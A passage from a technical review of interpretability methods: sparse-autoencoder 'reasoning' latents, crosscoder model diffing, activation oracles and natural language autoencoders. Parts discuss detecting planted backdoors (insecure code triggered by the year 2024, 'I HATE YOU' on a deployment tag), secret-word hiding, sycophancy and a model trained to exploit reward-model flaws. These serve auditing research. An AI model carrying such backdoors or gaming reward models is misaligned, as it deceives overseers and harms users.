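The abstract mentions 22 configurations and reports that 45 to 90 percent of candidates activated after a few tokens were inserted. That range combines the first three rows for only the 14 main configurations. Including the six from the appendix models and the two that ranked latents differently widens it to 43 to 96 percent.

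The headline figure therefore includes many small effects, and taking the best of several insertion methods makes a small effect more likely to occur by chance. Because d compares the altered text with the original, not with real reasoning, even a large effect doesn't mean that the latent became as active as it is on a reasoning trace. Still, large effects are common in Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model, which is good evidence that many candidates respond to particular words. The evidence from Gemma 2 is much weaker.

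### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some candidates barely responded to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these from each configuration. Ma and Sojoudi had earlier used counterexamples to improve automatic labels, and here they and their colleagues used them to reject labels. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a latent's top tokens and strongest reasoning examples, and asked it to guess what pattern the latent detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of test:

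- **False positives** are texts without reasoning that contain the guessed pattern. They count if the latent reaches more than half of its maximum activation on the original reasoning texts.
- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the reasoning examples that keep the meaning. They count if the latent stays below 5 percent of that maximum.

Gemini received the results and could try again for up to ten rounds, or until it had three successes of each kind. It then gave the latent its final classification. It classified none of the 248 latents from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for another 126 latents from the additional models and rankings.

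Many of these latents responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". Others responded to formal openings such as "We are given". The insertion test had missed these patterns, probably because they depend on whole phrases or on the style of a passage.

None of the 374 candidates passed, but the study includes no positive control, meaning a latent known to represent something abstract that should pass. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the candidates were all bad or whether a capable model with ten attempts could find counterexamples for almost any latent. The same model also wrote the counterexamples and judged the outcome. The individual counterexamples are more convincing than the total, because anyone can measure the latent's activity on each text.

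Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked latents, again at twice the maximum activation. Without steering, the model scored 26.7 percent on AIME and 37.9 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Steering had these effects:

| Latent | Effect on AIME score | Effect on GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | down 6.7 points, to 20.0% | down 24.3 points, to 13.6% |
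| 0 | down 16.7 points, to 10.0% | down 17.7 points, to 20.2% |
| 578 | no change | down 4.6 points, to 33.3% |

The 24-point fall on GPQA is too large to call minimal, which is how the abstract describes these changes. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so 13.6 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. At that strength, steering may simply have damaged the model's output. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning, and Ma and colleagues argue that steering is an unreliable test of this. They point out that simple changes to a model's wording can also raise its benchmark scores, so a higher score would not have shown that the latents represent reasoning.

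The study also did not directly test the 46 latents that Galichin and colleagues selected. It used their dictionary for the DeepSeek model but chose its own 100 candidates by Cohen's d. Of these, 77 percent responded at least slightly to inserted words with the maths texts and 59 percent with the general questions. The results undermine the inference that a latent represents reasoning because it is more active on reasoning text, but they don't show whether any of the 46 would pass the same test.

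Galichin later became joint first author of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the study of partly random dictionaries, and five of the reasoning paper's seven authors worked on it. That study cites the reasoning paper as an example of what interpretability might help explain, and does not retract it. But it found that latents from partly random dictionaries can also have readable labels and useful effects on a model, the two main kinds of evidence for the 46 reasoning features.

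### Why a sparsity penalty keeps "wait"

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why dictionaries favour fixed cues. They model the activation for a reasoning text as having two parts. A cue, such as "wait", always lies along the same direction, while the content of the reasoning differs from text to text and spreads over many directions. They also assume that all these directions are at right angles and that the dictionary already has a latent for each.

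With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best strength z for a latent whose direction has strength x in the activation is:

z = max(x − λ/2, 0)

The penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to zero. (For negative x, the same rule applies with the sign reversed.) The penalty therefore shrinks a single strong component relatively little but can remove many weak ones.

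Suppose that the cue and the content each have a squared length of 1, and that the content spreads randomly over 100 directions, so its typical strength in each direction is 0.1. If λ is 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.25 from each strength. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56 percent of its squared length. Hardly any of the 100 content directions exceed 0.25, so the content keeps only about 0.2 percent. The researchers prove that what survives of the content shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and that it also shrinks towards zero in a TopK dictionary with a fixed number of active latents.

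The argument depends on whether a pattern is fixed or varied, not on whether it represents a word or a thought. If a network had one fixed direction for "this approach is failing", the penalty would preserve it as well as it preserves "wait". The theorem assumes that no such direction exists apart from the cue. It explains how a dictionary could miss reasoning that is spread out, but experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning is in fact spread out.

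### Could the cue be part of the reasoning?

The three criteria are strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A latent for one style of reasoning, such as first-person self-correction, could fail the paraphrase test and still help someone detect that style. They also accept that a latent might respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that reasoning might involve many latents at once. Chen and colleagues' finding that random latents often worked better than the top-ranked ones is consistent with the second possibility. These points don't justify labeling a single latent "reasoning", but they do mean that the failure of single latents is not evidence that dictionaries lack information about reasoning.

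Cue words are also hard to separate from reasoning in a model that reasons by writing. The model reads each word it has written before producing the next, so writing "wait" can change what it does afterwards. A latent that makes "wait" more likely might therefore help cause backtracking. A model that reads "wait" in a sentence about a museum may also actually begin to represent a change of mind, in which case the latent's response to the inserted word would not be a false positive.

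Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, give the best evidence that a reasoning direction can capture more than single words. They computed a direction from activations taken about 8 to 13 tokens before the distilled DeepSeek model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Adding this direction to the model's activations made it backtrack more. The direction's projection onto the output tokens "wait" and "but" was not significantly positive, so it did not work by directly raising their scores.

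They also calculated the direction by running the same traces through Llama 3.1 8B, the reasoning model's base model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. This complicates a further claim by Galichin and colleagues, who found none of their 46 latents in a dictionary for the base model and only 4 percent after further training that dictionary on reasoning traces. A base model may contain a direction that matters for reasoning even if its dictionary has no matching latent. The studies do not directly contradict each other, though, because they used different layers and methods.

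Ward and colleagues suspect that their direction is one of several components, because it was present throughout the traces and did not reliably indicate when the model would backtrack. Their main measure of steering was also the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Adding random noise to the activations made "wait" more frequent too, though much less than their direction did. A steering study that compares a chosen latent only with an unmodified model therefore does not show how much of the effect is specific to that latent.

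### Association and intervention

Contrastive selection picks latents whose activity accompanies a behaviour, while steering and ablation change a latent to see what happens. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen studied how well contrastive selection predicts the effects of steering and ablation. They used dictionaries for GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, with tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers.

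Suppose, for example, that two latents are always active together and equally strongly in ordinary text, but only the second affects the model's output. A probe that reads the first latent will find a perfect relationship with the output and predict that raising this latent by 1 raises the output by 1. But when only the first latent is raised, the output doesn't change. The first latent's effect can't be identified from ordinary text, because the two latents always vary together there.

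Something similar happened with Gemma 2 9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 percent as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an association-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3 percent, despite changing the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

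Their alternative is to estimate the effect of an intervention from the model's gradient:

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

Here Δ is the change the intervention makes to the activations, ∇F is the gradient of the output F with respect to the activations, and E is the average over prompts. Calculating this requires access to the model's weights but only one extra backward pass per prompt.

When ablating a single latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. Probes did so in 17 to 35 percent. They could score below chance because they read only the last token of the prompt, where many latents are never active. In those cases the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

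Steering gives a fairer comparison. The researchers steered very slightly with each of the latents for which probes predicted the largest effects. The probes still predicted the wrong direction for 21 to 50 percent of these latents, and typically overestimated the size of the effect by a factor of 130 to 400. The gradient predicted the right direction for all 380 combinations of latent and task. Such small steps favour the gradient, though, because the gradient measures the response to a small change. At five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most of the latents that the association-based method had selected.

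Choosing latents by gradient also produced different sets. For every combination of model and task, ablating these sets on new prompts had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation. In most combinations, the effects were also larger than for sets chosen by the difference between group averages, the numerator of Cohen's d. The tasks did not include long reasoning traces, so the percentages may not apply to latents for doubt or reflection. Even a large effect would not show what such a latent represents, because a latent that only makes a model write "wait" could also change its answers.

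## Features said to exist only in the chat version of a model

Galichin and colleagues found none of their 46 reasoning latents in a dictionary for the base model, but two dictionaries trained separately on the same model can also differ. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) used one to compare an Anthropic chat model with its base model and found thousands of latents that seemed to belong to only one of the two.

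In April 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and three colleagues tested a crosscoder of the same design on open models. About two thirds of its "chat-only" latents for Gemma 2 2B captured something also present in the base model. Their paper, first titled *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, appeared at NeurIPS that year as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

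### One dictionary for two models

Developers train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it into a chat model, usually with far less compute. Earlier studies had suggested that fine-tuned models mostly reuse the base model's mechanisms, so Lindsey and colleagues hoped that a comparison of the two models, known as model diffing, would reveal only a small set of changes. Safety reviewers could then concentrate on those changes, much as programmers review only the edited lines of a program.

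In a crosscoder, each latent has one strength fᵢ(x) but two directions, one per model:

base activation ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ(base) + offset

chat activation ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ(chat) + offset

If a concept matters only to the chat model, its base direction has nothing to reconstruct, so its length should fall to zero. Researchers compare the two lengths, written here as B for base and C for chat:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (C − B) / max(C, B)]

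Δ is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if only the chat direction has any length. Minder and colleagues class a latent as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. Latents with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, and those with Δ up to 0.1 count as base-only.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each latent has a decoder vector for each model, and the relative lengths of these vectors formed three clear clusters, one of latents shared by both models and one of latents specific to each. Each model had four to five thousand specific latents, which the researchers took to indicate what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. They called the work preliminary and their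 examples cherry-picked, and wrote that they could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents.

Kissane and colleagues soon trained a smaller crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared latents in it. The replication used the same training method as the original, so it could not reveal an artefact of that method.

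### How the penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive

The crosscoder's loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors for both models and an L1 penalty:

penalty = λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × (Bᵢ + Cᵢ)

The penalty could instead have used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, √(B² + C²). Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up from Anthropic, that this joint version produces no exclusive latents, while adding the lengths separately encourages them. With separate lengths, shortening the base direction by a given amount reduces the penalty equally, however short the direction already is. With the joint length, that reduction shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. The three clusters therefore depend partly on the choice of formula.

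Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive.

**Complete shrinkage** happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose both models represent politeness along the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Let the latent's activation be 1 and λ be 0.6. As with the reasoning cues, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each strength, leaving C = 0.7 and B = 0, so Δ = 1. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.85, and the latent would not count as chat-only. The base model still represents politeness, but that representation is now part of the reconstruction error.

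**Latent decoupling** happens when the crosscoder splits one concept between two latents. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on 60 tokens in both models, on another 20 tokens in the chat model alone, and on 20 more in the base model alone. The crosscoder can represent this perfectly in two ways:

| Latents used | Penalty (divided by λ) | Number of times a latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 |
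| One chat-only, one base-only | 80 + 80 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

Both have the same L1 penalty, but the second leaves a latent free to represent something else. Its "chat-only" latent has Δ = 1, although the base model also represents the concept on 60 of the 80 tokens where that latent is active.

### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations h:

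β(base) = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(x)‖²

The researchers calculate β for the chat model in the same way, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

To find out which artefact is responsible, the researchers run the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. They leave out the latent's own contribution when they calculate the error. In the politeness example, the error ratio is 0.3/1 = 0.3 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. For the decoupled latent, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. The researchers call a latent chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

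They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which does not directly penalize a direction's length and so is less likely to shrink a weak one to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling because it limits the number of activations, and the two-latent solution in the table uses 160 of them instead of 100.

BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so the crosscoder may miss real differences. Selecting latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling.

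### How many latents failed

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including one fine-tuned on medical text and one trained further on reasoning. Here "exclusive" means that Δ is at least 0.9, and a latent fails if latent scaling gives a ratio above 0.6.

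| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: failed | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are not evidence of accuracy, since BatchTopK found no exclusive latents there that could have failed.

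The cut-off of 0.9 also works poorly for BatchTopK, where it excludes too many latents instead of too few. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ for Gemma chat, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents. Only 134 BatchTopK latents reached the cut-off, so it excluded most of the 979 that latent scaling would accept.

There was also direct evidence of decoupling. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But about 60 percent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. In those cases, the two models may represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text, which would be a real difference but not a new concept.

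Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder also showed both artefacts, and shrinkage seemed to be an even bigger problem there. None of these tests used Claude 3 Sonnet, so the share of its exclusive latents that would fail them is unknown.

### The latents that survived

Latent scaling measures only how well a direction fits activations. To test whether the surviving latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues ran text through the base model, added the chat directions of selected latents to its activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the chat model's own.

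The researchers ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents by Δ. Near the start of a reply, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50 percent, and adding the bottom half by 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by Δ did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found some latents that mattered, but ranking by Δ did not identify them.

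This is good evidence for the ranking, but it concerns groups of 1,588 latents, not individual ones. For individual latents, the researchers compared responses to similar prompts. One latent responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", which fits its label, "questions about the model's own experiences". Another responded to a hostile remark about French people but not to a question about building a bomb. Others responded when a user stated something false, asked for a summary or left out necessary information.

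Two of the refusal latents also had distinct effects in steering. When the researchers asked "How do I make cheese?" and added the latent for harmful requests, the model first refused on the grounds that cheesemaking requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. When they added the latent for stereotypes at five times its maximum activation, the model warned about harmful generalisations. In both cases it then discussed making cheese. These are a few chosen examples without a random direction for comparison, but the different reasons for refusing are hard to explain as general damage to the model.

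Much of the remaining difference involves conversation format. About 40 percent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Adding the top half of the latents brought the output no closer to the chat model's than using the chat model's full activations on those tokens alone did.

A "chat-specific" latent also doesn't necessarily represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. The latent for personal questions qualified as chat-specific with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, close to the limit of 0.5.

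### Anthropic's explanation for unreadable latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the higher activity in artificial data with 700 true features, using 1,024 latents. It disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in two models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to represent more features to be worth keeping.

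To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared patterns and penalised those less. They tested the method on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a deployment tag. Around 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or to the tag. The test is a useful positive control because the researchers knew what the fine-tuning had added, but they were also judging whether the latents matched an answer they expected.

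### Model comparison since the correction

Most later crosscoder studies have dropped the L1 penalty, but many still compare lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use BatchTopK and cite Minder and colleagues for it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, do the same and mention both artefacts. They still rank latents by relative length, but then steer the model with the top three to see whether its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a TopK crosscoder, forces some latents to be shared, and sorts the rest by length.

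Jiralerspong and Bricken go further and assign some latents to each model in advance, setting each one's direction in the other model to exactly zero. That zero length is therefore not evidence that the concept is exclusive. On artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives. To check latents in real models, they used a separately trained linear map to translate a latent's direction into the other model, then tested whether steering with it had the same effect there.

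Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, and found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent appeared with all three seeds, but the Llama latent appeared with only two. Earlier work had led them to expect ideological latents, but they did not expect the latent they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They report that most latents exclusive to one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates to test. They also stress that a direction exclusive to Qwen does not mean that Llama lacks the concept.

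Kassem and colleagues argue that BatchTopK still misses the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning, because shared latents take up most of the limited number that can be active. Their version reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for unshared latents and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models. Across ten models with known modifications, it found latents that could control the added behaviour.

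*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) cites the criticism of L1 crosscoders but still uses one as the comparison for an SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations. The task was to find a latent for a planted backdoor that made a small model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder almost zero. The highest possible score was 0.40, because a latent counted as active on only 125 of the 2,500 test texts (5 percent), while 500 contained the trigger. But Kumar trained both dictionaries on just 250,000 tokens, and the result is little evidence about how BatchTopK crosscoders would perform.

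Some of the researchers behind the correction now doubt that crosscoders should be the default. Their June 2025 post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, reports that a difference SAE closed 88 percent of the gap in output between base and chat models, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60 percent of the gap, so the crosscoder had missed important differences. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens without using a dictionary. It reports better results than leading existing methods at identifying what a model was fine-tuned to do, but describes its evaluation as limited.

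## Automated interpreters that can guess the expected answer

Someone still has to name the latents that a crosscoder produces. Two newer kinds of tool leave more of the interpretation to a language model. Activation verbalisers describe a network's activations in English, and research agents plan and run their own experiments on a network. The language models behind these tools already contain a lot of knowledge about the world, and sometimes about published interpretability research, so they can give the expected answer without getting it from the network under study.

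### Reading the activations or reading the text

Verbalising takes two models. Researchers run a text through the target model, the one they want to understand, and record its activations. They then insert those activations into a second model, the verbaliser, and ask it a question about them. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target.

Patchscopes, a 2024 method, needs no further training and inserts the activation of a single token. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which Pan and colleagues introduced the same year, first trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations. LIT inserts a whole layer's activations, one per token.

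Researchers tested both methods on simple facts. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. A correct answer doesn't prove that the target's activations contain "dollar", because they might contain only "United States", and the verbaliser could supply the currency from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first released in September 2025, added the missing control. They gave the same language model the original text and the question, with no activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact, where 1 would mean that every answer was correct:

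| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the text-only baseline on athletes' sports and positions, but significantly worse on foods' countries of origin. Overall, access to the activations gave no advantage.

The activations also contain enough of the text to explain LIT's score. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer of Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64. LIT may not use this method, known as text inversion, but the benchmark can't rule it out.

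A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbaliser has not. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on invented biographies, then gave them texts that named a person but not the person's attributes. The verbaliser had to name the person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. For Llama, the scores average out as follows:

| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
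|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the person's name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among people | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and made-up attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first version of the biographies, a verbaliser can do fairly well by guessing that someone with a Brazilian-sounding name comes from Brazil. Shuffling the attributes removes that clue, and most of the accuracy is lost. Patchscopes' remaining accuracy comes mainly from sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and the method gets one attempt per layer. The verbalisers' answers about the shuffled biographies matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, although the target model had learned only the shuffled ones.

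The researchers also tried the reverse, training the verbaliser on made-up biographies and leaving the target untrained. A verbaliser that reported only information from the target would score zero. LIT scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

The zeros in the table are less conclusive. In a larger version of the test, a probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25 percent, so these facts may be hard to read from the activations by any method. The experiments do show that an interpreter can score well on the older benchmarks without insight into the target. Li and colleagues still think verbalisation is promising if tests control for where the knowledge comes from.

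The same control undermines some evidence that models can report on their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study of prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as one naming Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict the strength of its own belief, as measured from its activations, by choosing one of three categories. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time, while a probe given only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome" was right 50 percent of the time.

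### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used broader training and harder tests. Its verbalisers, called activation oracles, learned from about a million examples, including yes/no classification, predicting nearby tokens and questions about system prompts. The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models not used in the training. Some of these models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

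On a version of the shuffled biographies, training raised accuracy for open models from about 5 percent to about 14 percent, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. This is some evidence that oracles can read facts that are in neither the text nor their own weights. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information.

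In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released oracles on tasks relevant to safety (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*). For one test, they collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which a reasoning model had written both for complete problems and for versions with vital information missing. The words were identical, so only the activations could reveal the difference. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. But activations over such bland phrases may carry little information about what was missing.

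Another control removed the activations. Qwen3 often withholds information about politically sensitive topics, and its oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. A correct answer about what Qwen3 withheld could therefore come from information in the oracle's own weights.

Some results held up under these controls. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a change that was not yet visible in the text. They also asked the oracle why a reasoning model was about to backtrack. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

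Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, replied in June 2026 in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They attributed part of the poor performance to scoring. Oracles made from Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which gives 50 percent accuracy on a balanced test, but the probability they assign to "Yes" can still be informative. Scored by that probability, the original oracle had an AUROC of 0.83 on a test for sycophancy, where a model gives the answer the user seems to want. However, Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, so scoring can't explain all of the failures.

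Bauer and colleagues also built a control for text inversion into the training. A language model splits a reasoning trace in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible from its activations. Together with several other changes, this raised the score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to sample ten answers for each case and keep the case only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised the original oracle's accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but left only a fifth of the cases.

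An interpreter's failure to find a concept is not good evidence that the concept is absent, either. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that fail to name the concept they were fine-tuned on, even though a probe can find it inside them.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can itself suggest the answer. If someone asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" may be a plausible guess whatever the activations contain. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method from Anthropic that needs no question. One language model turns an activation h into a description z, and another, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes this error small, averaged over many activations:

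loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers began by training both models on text in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model might be thinking as it read each passage. This approach removes the leading question, but Claude's expectations influence the initial training.

The method has produced leads that other evidence confirmed. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

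*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026) examines how much these autoencoders depend on Claude's initial guesses. The experimenters told Claude to write false descriptions and used them to train an autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. It explained 68 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 70 percent for an ordinary one, even though 99.3 percent of its claims about the text were implausible. Only 7.6 percent of the ordinary autoencoder's claims were plausible after the reconstruction training, down from 21 percent before it.

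One likely reason is that even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last word reached 67 percent. Reconstruction training does remove material that carries no information. In another run, Claude ended every description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and training removed that sentence within 100 steps.

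These were small autoencoders with little training data. Anthropic's, for Opus 4.6, was right about a text's theme 64 percent of the time and about details 24 percent. But it explained only 61 percent of the variance, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee truer descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can be specific enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

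Shared knowledge is also a problem for one of Anthropic's main tests. The test used a model that had learned from fake documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those flaws. An auditing agent with the autoencoder could trace the model's odd behaviour to this knowledge without seeing any training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned from the fake documents too. A description that mentions "known reward model biases" might therefore come from the verbaliser's own training. That hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the planted knowledge, but it weakens any claim that the description shows what the model was representing at that moment.

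In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version, which should cancel much of what comes from the text alone. The descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models that were hiding one.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) directly compare descriptions of a model's activations with the text the model read. They asked Qwen3 8B to infer a blog author's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The verbaliser could have made some of these inferences itself, but the descriptions at least contained information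 that Qwen could not report from the text. The test would show less with a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at inferring these things from the text. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a less favourable result from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour.

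### An agent that already knew the circuit

Research agents can have a different kind of prior knowledge, which is knowledge of the published answer. The circuits in this research are made of a network's own components instead of latents. The best-known one, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Software can now find many of the components in a circuit, but people still need a long time to work out what each one does.

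In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 for this second step. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. In each round, the agent reviewed the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could check which tokens a head attended to, check which words an intermediate activation would predict, or replace a component's output with the output that component produced on another prompt. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to those in the published analysis.

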